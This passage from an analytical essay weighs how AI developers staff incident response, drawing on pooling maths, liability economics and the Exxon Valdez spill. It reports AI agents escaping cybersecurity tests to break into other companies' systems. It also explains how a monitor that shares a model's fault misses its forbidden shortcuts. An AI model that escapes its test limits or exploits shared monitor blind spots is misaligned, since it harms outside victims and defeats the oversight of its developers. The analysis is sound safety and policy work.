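The saving disappears if one cause hits every company. Suppose all ten use the same software, and once in 20 years a flaw in it causes an incident at all of them. Each company's risk is still 5% a year, but the pool now sits idle for 19 years and then gets ten calls at once. To help everyone, it would need 150 people, as many as ten separate teams. In the table, the pool always has 30 people and chooses at random which companies to help when it can't help everyone.

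| Cause of the incidents | Years in which the pool is too small | Chance that a member with an incident gets no team |
|---|---|---|
| Always separate | 1.2% | about 2.5% |
| Shared in one incident out of five | about 1.6% | about 17% |
| Always shared | 5% | 80% |

The middle row is the most worrying because the pool's overall record would look almost as good as before. The pool would be too small in only 1.6% of years, but a member in trouble would have about a one-in-six chance of getting nobody.

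Incidents at different AI developers probably share causes more often than the first row assumes. The July incident needed responders at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, and Anthropic's incidents, like OpenAI's, began in cybersecurity tests that failed to keep models off real systems. In a readiness checklist based on the July incident, SANS, a security training company, asks organisations whether they have rehearsed two or more severe incidents in the same week, and whom they would call if a supplier's internal test broke into their systems.

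Pooling already works on a national scale for ordinary cyberattacks. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, helped with more than 1,500 incident responses in 2025–26, according to ACS's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs*. That is about four a day, enough to keep specialists in practice. But the total rose by 20% in a year, and a pool needs spare staff when all its members need more help at the same time.

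Outside firms also face pressure to cut standby staff. Deepwatch, which monitors other companies' networks, laid off about a third of its workforce in 2025. Tech.co's *Cybersecurity Firm Deepwatch Fires One Third of Workforce for AI* quotes Deepwatch's chief executive as saying the company was reorganising to speed up its investment in AI and automation. Many of the lost jobs were in teams that handle monitoring and incident response, according to The National CIO Review's *Layoffs Follow Deepwatch's Push Into AI-Led Security Operations* (2025). A client that had replaced its own team with such a firm might not notice the cuts until it called for help. A retainer should therefore give the client the right to test the firm's response time without warning.

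### Could outsiders handle an AI incident?

Hired responders can do much of the work in an incident like July's, because stolen passwords and hijacked servers look much the same whether a person or a model is responsible. Hugging Face used outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike.

Questions about the model itself are harder. To find out why it misbehaved, an investigator has to examine training data, model weights, prompt histories and output logs instead of a copied hard disk. Network World's *AI agents are reshaping the threat landscape, shifting IT skills requirements* describes this as an emerging speciality. Few retainer firms are likely to have many such specialists, and those they have won't know the quirks of an unreleased model. The people with the most relevant experience work for rival developers, but mutual aid is awkward because a developer in a crisis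 may not want to give a competitor's engineers access to its weights.

Outsiders can learn some of this if they start early. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to models and training. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's proposals relatively toothless and says it is unclear what such access would look like in practice. Evaluators who had worked inside a company for months would know its systems and could help in an emergency, even though they aren't responders. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the July agents' behaviour from outside, but only after the containment, when a delay of a few days no longer mattered much.

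Giving outsiders access also adds a security risk, because an intruder could steal any account that can reach model weights. A developer could create the accounts beforehand, leave them disabled and require two employees to switch them on, but then it needs two employees who answer at night. Retainers and pools are therefore better for supplying investigators on the second day than for supplying someone to halt a run in the first half-hour.

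Companies can share knowledge more easily than staff. After the July incident, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, compiled a review with Hugging Face and several hundred security chiefs. Nvidia, the chip maker, announced an Open Secure AI Alliance, which aims to give defenders open models and tools that they can run themselves. Either could make a company's responders more effective, but the company would still need its own people to use the advice and tools.

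### Automation

Software can monitor systems at all hours, and its skills don't fade after a quiet year. *Streamlining security investigations with agents*, from Slack's security team, describes a design in which one AI agent directs an investigation by questioning expert agents, each with its own data. One expert covers logins and permissions, and another covers cloud systems. The directing agent uses their findings to choose the next question. An engineer might ask the same questions, but would have to do so between other tasks.

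Kyndryl, which runs computer systems for other companies, used automation to cut the number of analysts who respond to possible breaches from 80 to fewer than 40 in about a year, Holmes (2025) reported in *Special Report*, a newsletter from The Information. Kyndryl's software, from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, isolates a laptop that shows signs of malware until a person can investigate, and closes the case itself if it finds nothing. Scott Owenby, who oversees the company's internal security, said the number of incidents needing a person had fallen by 90% to 400 a day. He put the cost of the software at around $600,000 a year, far less than the company saved on staff.

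By those figures, analysts used to handle about 4,000 incidents a day, or 50 each, and now handle a little over ten each. Owenby also said that the software cuts the human time on an incident from hours to minutes. Most incidents can't have taken hours before, since 80 analysts working eight-hour days would have had less than ten minutes for each. The incidents were mostly suspicious logins and infected laptops, rather than ones in which a model causes or threatens serious harm. Most of the people who left were junior analysts who did routine work, and Kyndryl kept the senior analysts who investigate larger incidents.

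Kyndryl's experience is good evidence that a company can automate its daily queue, but weak evidence that it can do without standby staff. Kyndryl automated a steady stream of similar cases and could check thousands of times a day whether the software was right. An AI developer's worst incidents are rare and may not resemble one another. Automation may also not save a small team money. Owenby reckons that a company with ten people in its security centre would spend more on the product than it saved, and a developer's standby team might have 15.

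Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI is widely used in security work, although the companies behind them sell security products. Prophet Security surveyed 250 professionals, whose organisations left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. IT-Online reported in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) that 60% of them said an ignored alert had later become a material incident. This may be the best argument for automation, because a human team can't respond to an alert it never opens. Among organisations already using AI, 72% had cut investigation time by at least a quarter.

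Few of these organisations let the software act alone. The start-up Strike48 surveyed 534 security and IT leaders and found that 74% used AI agents in security operations, but only 30% gave them high or full autonomy (Infosecurity Magazine, *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*). In 47% of teams, a person carried out or approved each action. Another survey, by the security company Barracuda, found that 69% of respondents combined automation with human investigation and decisions (Help Net Security, *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike*, 2026).

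Survey results differ on whether AI is reducing jobs. In Barracuda's survey, 56% of respondents reported staff reductions linked to AI, split evenly between junior and senior roles. In Prophet's, 57% expected AI to change security jobs over the next two years without reducing their number. Respondents to Strike48's survey were mostly retraining junior analysts or moving them into investigation, and 30% were hiring more of them. Some of the difference may be because Barracuda asked about past cuts, while Prophet asked about expectations.

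If companies cut junior analysts, they may run short of senior ones later, because an investigator who can make sense of a strange incident has usually looked at many ordinary ones first. Patricia Titus, a security chief at the vendor Abnormal AI, told Infosecurity Magazine (*AI SOCs Will Still Need SOC Analysts, Security Vendors Say*, 2026) that her team no longer needed five full-time junior analysts and that she had turned their work into a programme for student interns. She still thinks abolishing the role would be foolish, partly because someone has to take over if the AI stops working.

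### When the responding software has the same fault

An AI developer has an extra reason to worry about automated monitoring failing, because the monitor may run on the same model that is causing the trouble. If a model has learned to treat a forbidden shortcut as acceptable, a copy of it reading the logs may not flag the shortcut. Shared faults like this are likely to matter more than how well the monitor performs in ordinary tests. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of failures when it doesn't share the fault and all of them when it does. If it shares the fault in 5% of cases, it misses about 6% overall. Cutting its miss rate in the other cases to a tenth only reduces the total to 5.1%. Cutting the shared cases from 5% to 1% would reduce it to 2%.

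The developer can reduce the shared cases by using a model from another company, or fixed rules that halt a run whenever it reaches a forbidden address. Fixed rules don't have a model's blind spots, but they catch only what their writers anticipated. They can also fail for other reasons, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did.

An AI agent that can disable accounts and isolate machines could lock out the human responders, by malice or by mistake. Ledesma (2026), in *The SOC Is No Longer Human-First, And That Changes Everything*, warns that attackers who gained control of an AI system directing a company's defences could issue harmful commands at machine speed. Ledesma works for a security vendor and describes a possibility, not an actual incident. Before trusting an agent to act alone, 46% of respondents in Strike48's survey wanted technical limits it could not exceed, and 40% wanted a reliable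 way to undo its actions.

Containment can also remove the tools that responders need. If a developer shuts down a model everywhere, any response agents that run on it stop too, just as the work of tracing the damage begins. Hugging Face lost its tools for a different reason. After using AI to detect the break-in, it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they did not distinguish between a responder studying an attack and someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it says such work would normally take.

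Some developers now offer approved security staff access to their most capable models for cybersecurity work, as SC Media notes in *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. This access does not help if the provider has had to turn the model off. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. An AI developer could do the same with a model unrelated to its own, and hold at least one drill a year in which staff work with its own models switched off.

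## The case that firms will keep too little because others bear the harm

An AI developer pays for its own drills, retainers and standby staff, but much of the harm they prevent would fall on other people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff had to deal with the consequences. Economists call harm to people who are neither the firm nor its customers a negative externality. A company that counts only its own losses may cut a team that is well worth keeping for society as a whole.

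### When cutting the team pays

Take the hypothetical team of 15 again, which costs $9 million a year and averts $50 million of expected harm. Let *s* be the share of that harm that the company would otherwise bear itself, through damages, fines, lost sales and so on. The company gains from keeping the team only if

*s* × (expected benefit) > cost.

The company breaks even on the team if it bears 18% of the harm the team prevents ($9 million ÷ $50 million). If it bears only 10%, the team saves it $5 million a year, so it gains $4 million a year by cutting the team. Everyone else loses $45 million a year, so society as a whole is $41 million a year worse off.

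Even a selfish company may keep a very valuable team. If the team prevents harm worth 20 times its cost, the company will keep it as long as the company would bear more than 5% of that harm itself, but that threshold rises to half if the team prevents harm worth only twice its cost.

A company that cuts its dedicated team may also replace it with something cheaper, such as shared duty. Suppose shared duty costs $3 million a year and averts 70% as much harm as the dedicated team does.

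| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Expected harm averted | Net gain to society | Net gain to a company bearing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No responders | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Shared duty | $3 million | $35 million | $32 million | $0.5 million |
| Dedicated team | $9 million | $50 million | $41 million | −$4 million |

This company would choose shared duty, and society would lose $9 million a year instead of $41 million. The company would gain from spending another $6 million on a dedicated team only if it bore at least 40% of the harm. Third-party harm is therefore a better reason to expect companies to settle for shared duty than to expect them to have no responders at all.

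The share of the harm a company bears also affects how many people it hires. Under the hiring rule described earlier, 15 responders would be best for society. A company that bears half the harm would hire about nine. A company that bears a tenth would hire nobody, because even the first responder would save it only $300,000 a year and cost $600,000.

### What makes the company's share small

A company can't pay out more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 as a $30,000 loss.

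In Shavell's model, care costs *x* and lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would cause a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A company whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*, so if it is indifferent to risk, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It therefore takes less care than is best for society, and none if its assets are low enough.

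Care in this model makes accidents less likely, but responders mostly reduce the harm an accident does, so a company may have no incentive to keep them. Suppose an incident does $2 billion of harm without a response team and $1 billion with one, and the company is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. A company with $200 million would go bankrupt either way, so the team saves it nothing.

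Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would accept the team as proper care, keeping the team protects the company from liability that could otherwise take everything it has. The next table applies both rules to an incident that happens once in 20 years.

| Company's assets | Expected yearly saving from the team, strict liability | Expected yearly saving from the team, negligence |
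|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $0 | $10 million |
| $1.1 billion | $5 million | $55 million |
| $2 billion or more | $50 million | $100 million |

The team costs $9 million, so under a negligence rule even the poorest of these companies would keep it. But if judges accept a written response plan as proper care, the company will write a plan and cut the team.

The largest AI developers have far more money than the companies in the table. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to the share-offering filing that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It could pay for a $2 billion incident many times over, and its money would run out only in a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions, the kind of event that worries many people most. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (Korea Times, 2026) puts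 the company's commitments to buy computing power at nearly $900 billion, so if it failed, victims might have to compete with suppliers for what was left.

A rich company can still escape paying for harm if nobody traces it to the company. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue that this should be treated as a separate problem from an inability to pay. If victims trace only half of the harm, the company pays half as much, whatever its assets. Searching old logs, as Anthropic did, can even cost a company money by revealing harm that no victim would have traced. A company that cares only about its own costs therefore has less reason to pay for detection than for containment.

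A legal limit on damages has much the same effect as having few assets. If a company can owe at most $500 million, it pays the same for a $1 billion incident as for a $2 billion one. A company can create its own limit by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts make the parent pay. Making the parent pay is one of the remedies Shavell considers.

Courts have not yet decided how much AI developers will owe for the harm their models cause. A coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If such suits succeed, developers will bear a larger share of the harm.

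### When insurance helps

Insurance can restore or remove a company's incentive to prepare, depending on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the company insures itself fully against the harm in the example. If the insurer can tell that the response team is ready, it can charge $50 million a year less, and the company will spend $9 million to get the discount. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same with or without the team, and the company saves $9 million by cutting the team.

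Shavell gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that has to insure a nuclear plant for $1 billion. With full cover, the company might skimp on inspections and staff training if these wouldn't change its premium. Without cover, it would have $200 million of its own at risk and might spend more on both. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) similarly concludes that laws requiring firms to insure tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken it when they can't.

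Readiness, like staff training, is harder for an insurer to inspect than a sprinkler system. The insurer can confirm in an afternoon that a duty roster exists, but to price readiness it would have to page staff without warning and base the premium on how quickly they acted.

AI developers may struggle to buy enough insurance. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors it might not be able to insure itself adequately against harm from its models, and that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. A lack of insurance would be bad for victims of the largest incidents, but for incidents whose damages Anthropic can pay, being uninsured gives it more reason to prepare than a policy with a flat premium would.

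Shavell also explains why a company with few assets may not want insurance. A man with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of his premium on losses he would not have had to pay.

### Managers who leave first

The person who decides to cut the team may bear even less of the harm than the company does. If a serious incident happens once in 20 years on average, a manager who cuts the team and stays four more years has an 81% chance of seeing none in that time. In that case, she leaves having saved $36 million with no serious incident on her record, and her successor has to rebuild the team or risk an incident without it.

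Owners who keep their shares for a long time have more to lose. According to The Korea Times, Dario Amodei and Anthropic's six other co-founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. They also control it through a special voting share, and thezvi expects them to keep control for a long time. This should make them more patient than a manager who stays four years. But the founders probably don't make day-to-day decisions, such as whether an engineer can skip other work for a drill.

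### Competition and the pressure of a share offering

A large developer is unlikely to cut 15 responders just to save their salaries. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. That is about $7.6 million an hour, enough to cover the team's yearly cost in 71 minutes.

Delay is a more plausible reason. A responder who can halt a training run can also delay a product, and customers may go to a competitor in the meantime. If false alarms cost the company $16 million a year in lost profits, the team's total cost to the company rises to $25 million, and the break-even share rises from 18% to 50%. Society loses less than $16 million because some of those profits go to the competitor, so the team costs the company more than it costs society as a whole.

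Current and former OpenAI staff have described pressure of this kind. Months before the July incident, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report republished by DT Next. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and had slowed some AI development.

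This testimony is unusually relevant because monitoring is the first stage of incident response, although the employees weren't complaining about a lack of standby staff. They said the executives gave the release date as the reason, not the cost of monitoring.

The Indian Express quotes David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team, as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He thinks new rules won't be enough and that the industry needs to talk about its culture, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. If he is right, a bigger budget for responders might not help much, since managers in a hurry could still ignore them.

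Staff who raise concerns may also be punished. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Their claims do not concern response budgets, but they could make an engineer who believes them hesitate to ask for more responders or to halt a run.

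A share offering can increase the pressure to grow. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Many investors were already worried that spending on AI wouldn't pay off. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slow growth could leave Anthropic short of cash, because its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models while many of its computing costs are fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also warned investors that more safety testing could hurt its competitive position.

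Amodei promised the opposite on the day of the listing. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, in Hindustan Times, quotes his message: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He argued that the company's stronger finances would help it do the right thing. He has a point, because Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion from the sale, enough to afford delaying a launch. But thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and a company that fears falling behind may rush even if it has plenty of cash.

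A planned offering also gives a company a selfish reason to keep responders, at least for a while, because a badly handled incident a week before the sale could cost it billions.

### What an incident costs the company anyway

One reason to doubt that companies will keep too few responders is that incidents are expensive for them too. Customers leave, regulators investigate, staff resign and work stops, as it did when OpenAI paused training after the July break-in. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results.

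These losses don't have to be large to justify the team. The team breaks even if it saves $180 million per incident, and Anthropic took in about $183 million a day from July to September. Many of Anthropic's costs are fixed, so a day without sales would cost it nearly that much. A team that shortened one shutdown by a day every 20 years would roughly pay for itself, even counting only Anthropic's own losses.

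Losing staff is also expensive. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. Some employees joined because of the company's stance on safety and might leave if it neglected an incident.

This argument is a good reply to the claim that large developers will drop their responders altogether. It is less convincing when an incident hurts outsiders while the company's own products keep working. And if customers leave because a model broke into another company, they may leave just as fast even when responders stop the break-in within an hour.

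Part of the penalty for an incident may also fall on competitors. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Because its rivals would suffer too, the company that caused the incident might not lose many customers to them. Each developer therefore has some reason to rely on the others' caution.

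### Do investors punish companies for harming outsiders?

Studies of share prices can test how much misconduct damages a company's reputation. When investors hear of misconduct, the company's share price falls in proportion to what they expect it to cost the company. Any loss in value that legal penalties can't explain is an estimate of lost reputation, meaning the business the company will lose because customers, suppliers and lenders trust it less.

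Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this test to companies that broke environmental laws. They collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and compared how each company's shares moved over the two days around the first press report with how they would have expected the shares to move. They had data on fines for 148 of the cases, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The companies lost value, but only about as much as their legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to damaged reputation.

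Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study and got the same result. In more recent data, share prices fell less, and reputational penalties were still insignificant on average.

The likely explanation is that the victims weren't customers. A paper mill's customers get the same paper whether or not the mill pollutes a river, and the people who live beside the river may never have bought any. The study doesn't measure how much harm the pollution did, so we can't tell whether the fines covered all of it. But it suggests that when a company harms outsiders, nearly all the pressure on it has to come from the law.

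Legal penalties were also erratic. An earlier version of the study, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine's *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (1999), found that penalties weren't related to company size and that very little else explained them. A manager who wants to cut a response team can easily assume the fine will be small.

Investors treat accounting fraud very differently. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $380 million, which divides as follows:

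| Source of the loss | Share of the loss | Loss for a $1 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| Shares falling to what honest accounts would have supported | 24.5% | $93 million |
| Expected fines and settlements | 8.8% | $33 million |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $253 million |

Lost reputation cost the companies more than seven and a half times as much as legal penalties. The companies had deceived investors, who could demand better terms the next time the company needed money. Companies lost more when they relied heavily on promises that their partners had to take on trust.

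The two studies differ in more than the victims. Fraud is deliberate and makes investors doubt everything else a company's managers have told them, whereas an AI incident may be an honest mistake. Both studies also cover only companies that got caught, so a company that expects to escape notice has less to fear than these averages suggest.

### Which result fits AI developers?

An AI incident can resemble either kind of case. Hugging Face was an outsider, like the people living beside the polluted river. But many of an AI company's customers give similar agents access to their own computers, so they also learn something about the product when the company's agents break in somewhere. This is a good reason to expect a larger reputational penalty than polluters face.

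The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show that customers penalize developers for safety incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their models in July, and OpenAI's was by far the larger. By thezvi's account, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% over the following quarter, but the company still struggled relative to OpenAI. He attributes this mostly to the quality of the two companies' models. If customers did penalize OpenAI for the break-in, a good new model seems to have outweighed the penalty.

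Investors were also forgiving. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78, but it sold them for $83, and they opened 34% above that. This suggests that a developer can disclose several break-ins and still raise a record sum four months later. It is weak evidence that incidents cost nothing, because investors may have already allowed for them in the price.

These companies are also much younger than most of those in the studies, which may make reputation more important to them. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran, and investors valued the company at about $2 trillion. They are paying mostly for future growth, which depends on customers continuing to trust the company. If a badly handled incident lowered its value by just 1%, shareholders would lose $20 billion, more than 100 times what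 the team would have to save in an incident to break even.

OpenAI is still private, so it has no daily share price that could fall after an incident. Its investors set a new price when it next raises money or sells shares to the public, and by then they may have forgotten the incident or learned that it was worse than they thought. A private company can still lose customers and staff right away, but its managers don't get the same immediate warning from the stock market.

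Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers could measure how its shares react to the next incident. They would need a large reaction to be sure the incident caused it, because the price fell 11% on the first day of trading, from $111.50 to around $99, with no incident to explain the drop.

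## Does readiness survive without a dedicated team? The Alyeska oil terminal, 1977 to 1989

A company that bears only part of the harm may let its responders go in quiet years. The oil terminal at Valdez, Alaska, provides a detailed test of how much readiness a company loses by doing so. Its operator, Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, was a consortium of seven oil companies and began loading tankers there in 1977. By about 1984, Alyeska had replaced its dedicated spill responders with terminal workers who had other jobs. On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground 28 miles away and spilled about 258,000 barrels of crude oil. The company president who defended the new arrangement and a manager who had warned against it both gave evidence to the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), which the state created to investigate the spill.

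### From a contractor to the dock workers

Alyeska at first paid a contractor to keep a full-time spill response crew at the terminal. In the early 1980s it gave the work to its own employees, who did nothing else. It then replaced this dedicated crew with many terminal workers trained to respond to spills alongside their other duties.

George Nelson, Alyeska's president for much of this period, told the commission that the last arrangement was "far and away the best" and more effective than any small group of specialists. His example was the Thompson Pass, a tanker that leaked about 1,700 barrels at the terminal in January 1989. Nelson said Alyeska had handled the leak very well and that the head of the state's environmental agency had agreed. Dan Lawn, who ran the agency's Valdez office, gave Alyeska a C, though he gave it an A for containing the oil at the start, because its workers had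 put a boom (a floating barrier) around the ship before it leaked.

A leak at the dock is about the easiest test of shared duty, since the workers and their equipment are already there. Still, it was a real spill of the size Alyeska considered most likely, so it counts in Nelson's favour.

James Woodle had spent 25 years in the US Coast Guard and commanded its safety office in Valdez before he became the terminal's marine superintendent in 1982. He told the commission that in his two years there, the average shift fell from 18 people to eight or ten. In theory, Alyeska would stop all other work during a major spill and send everyone to clean up. But their daily work was tying up and loading tankers and running the plant that treated ballast water, and nobody was free to maintain the response equipment.

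Woodle gave the example of five booms that the terminal could line up for an inspector. When he proposed inflating all five, someone told him never to suggest it again. The terminal didn't have enough workers to inflate them all at once. Alyeska used two of the booms for drills, and the terminal's managers weren't sure the other three worked.

Nelson and Woodle could both be right about the numbers, because Alyeska may have trained more people to respond while keeping fewer of them at the terminal at any one time. Alyeska shrank its shifts and ended the dedicated crew at about the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. A company that kept 18 people on every shift and trained them all might have done much better. The two men also disagreed about the motive. Woodle blamed tight budgets, whereas Nelson described the change as an improvement.

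Two small spills in 1986 are better evidence about divided duties than the disaster three years later. On 27 March, between 10 and 20 gallons of oil leaked at the terminal, and Alyeska still hadn't cleaned it up 12 hours later. Steven McCall, the Coast Guard officer in charge of the port, wrote that this was mainly because the response crew had left to dock two other ships. Coast Guard officers ended up directing Alyeska's workers. McCall reminded the company that it had promised to respond to spills without interruption, and he threatened to hold up ships if this happened again. Cleaning up 20 gallons doesn't take special technology or a large crew, so it's hard to explain the delay except by the conflict between the two jobs.

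After another spill on 13 April, a state official reported that cleanup equipment had failed and workers had been unavailable. Alyeska brought in contract labourers and an expert from Anchorage, who helped but came too late.

Alyeska looked better in drills, partly because it could prepare for them. The same official called a drill in June 1986 one of the company's better performances, but noted that its staff had spent at least a week getting the equipment to work. He wanted a surprise drill at 10 p.m. on 2 January. The state required an unannounced exercise that autumn. Alyeska's terminal superintendent wrote beforehand that the company did not intend to interrupt tanker traffic for it, and suggested a time when few ships were due. The crews practised on floating oranges instead of oil and passed, but only narrowly in one reviewer's opinion. An exercise at a quiet time doesn't test whether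 crews who know how to use a boom will leave a tanker half loaded to do so.

### How fewer responders can mean fewer recorded spills

According to Woodle, Alyeska's terminal recorded a great many spills from 1977 to 1980 and far fewer from 1981 to 1984. The records seemed to show that Alyeska needed responders less and less, but Woodle thought much of the drop came from the change in staffing.

When Alyeska had a dedicated crew, the crew went to every sighting of oil in or near the port, and each visit left a record. Without that crew, a supervisor who wanted to respond had to take somebody off a dock or stop loading a tanker. Supervisors were reluctant to do this, and nobody logged the spills that went unattended. Managers concluded from the lower count that they were doing a great job of preventing spills and didn't need much capacity to respond to them.

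The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers, since

recorded spills = actual spills × share that someone attends.

Suppose a terminal has 100 spills a year and a dedicated crew attends them all. The company then disbands the crew, and busy workers attend only 40% of spills. If spills rise to 150 a year, the log, which includes only attended spills, will show 60. A manager who reads it will think spills fell by 40% when they actually rose by half, and he could propose another cut in good faith. That cut will lower attendance again and make the next year's figures look even better.

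Woodle's explanation is plausible, but it rests on his own account. Some of the improvement may have been real, because a new terminal probably spills more oil in its first years, while workers learn their jobs and replace faulty parts. The sizes of the logged spills would help test his explanation. Workers can ignore a patch of oil beside the dock but not a thousand barrels, so if Woodle is right, small spills should have disappeared from the log while large ones remained. Better prevention would probably have reduced both. Counts from someone with no cleanup duties, such as a Coast Guard patrol, would be better evidence.

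AI developers could fool themselves in the same way, because their incident counts depend on how many people read logs and investigate strange alerts. If a company cuts those people, its count will probably fall even if its models behave no better.

### The warnings

On 15 April 1984, Woodle handed Nelson a three-page letter. He wrote that he seriously doubted Alyeska could contain and clean up a medium or large spill, because it had fewer workers, ageing equipment, little training and few experienced coordinators. Alyeska dismissed him within hours, according to the commission.

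The Los Angeles Times' *Alaska Oil Co-op Accused of Plan to Ignore Spills* quotes another warning from the letter, that with its present staff and equipment Alyeska should not even attempt to respond to spills beyond Valdez Narrows, the channel out of the port. The Exxon Valdez ran aground beyond the Narrows. Woodle had an obvious grievance against the company by the time he testified, but he had made his main claim in writing five years before the spill.

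Lawn, who worked for the state, reached similar conclusions. Two weeks after Woodle's dismissal, Lawn listed 18 problems at the terminal, including deep staff cuts, reduced training and outdated spill equipment. That December he reported that Alyeska kept its response barge ready in summer but stored all the equipment in winter.

Woodle later told the Los Angeles Times that the terminal had been "a cut, cut, cut operation" and that nobody could have kept it ready on its budget. He said Alyeska had asked him to sign letters assuring the state that the company had the people and equipment its spill plan required, and that he had refused. A company spokeswoman, Marnie Isaacs, said she didn't know whether anyone else had signed such letters.

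The same newspaper reported on a July 1988 telex that George Miller, a congressman and critic of the oil industry, had obtained. In it, an executive at one of the owners' shipping subsidiaries wrote that the owners had decided Alyeska would respond immediately to spills only in the part of Prince William Sound nearest the port. Farther out in the sound, which tankers cross on their way to sea, Alyeska would use only dispersants (chemicals that break oil into droplets), and the company that had spilled the oil would have to do the rest. Alyeska's approved plan, however, made it responsible for cleaning up tanker spills throughout the sound.

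Isaacs denied that Alyeska had meant to evade its duties and said the owners had been discussing the next plan, due in 1990. Miller's spokesman replied that the telex came from a discussion about buying equipment for the existing plan, and that none of the documents mentioned a new one. The telex alone doesn't show who was right. An internal briefing from 1988 is stronger evidence against Alyeska, because in it the company's vice president of operations said that Alyeska couldn't respond quickly even to the middle of the sound with the equipment it had.

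### What Alyeska promised and what it did

The Exxon Valdez struck Bligh Reef just after midnight. Alyeska heard by about 12:30 a.m. and began preparing equipment within 20 minutes. Skinner and Reilly (1989), in *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, a report to the US president, write that 28 people were working at the terminal by 5 a.m. Before the cuts, a shift had 18 people. By 6 a.m., 120 Alyeska staff were working in Valdez and Anchorage. That night, shared duty produced more people than a small specialist crew would have, as Nelson had argued it would.

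Alyeska's crew had trouble getting the response barge ready. Workers had used it for the Thompson Pass spill in January and then unloaded its equipment for cleaning, and a storm had damaged the bow. More than two months later, nobody had repaired or reloaded the barge. Much of the equipment lay under several feet of snow. Only one crew member was qualified to operate both the forklift that brought the equipment to the barge and the crane that lifted it aboard, so he had to switch between the two machines. Alyeska then moved its cranes to another dock to load pumps for emptying the tanker, because its staff believed the Coast Guard wanted that done first. The Coast Guard said it had only made a suggestion and hadn't known that the barge was empty.

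The table compares Alyeska's plan with its performance, using figures from the commission, the Los Angeles Times and the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1990).

| Task | Promised in the plan | March 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Load and prepare the barge | 2.5 hours | about 10 hours |
| Get the barge to the ship | 5 hours in all | 14 hours 24 minutes |
| Have aircraft ready to spray dispersant | 9 to 17 hours | more than 24 hours |
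| Recover the oil | a 100,000-barrel spill cleaned up in under 48 hours | fewer than 3,000 barrels in 72 hours |

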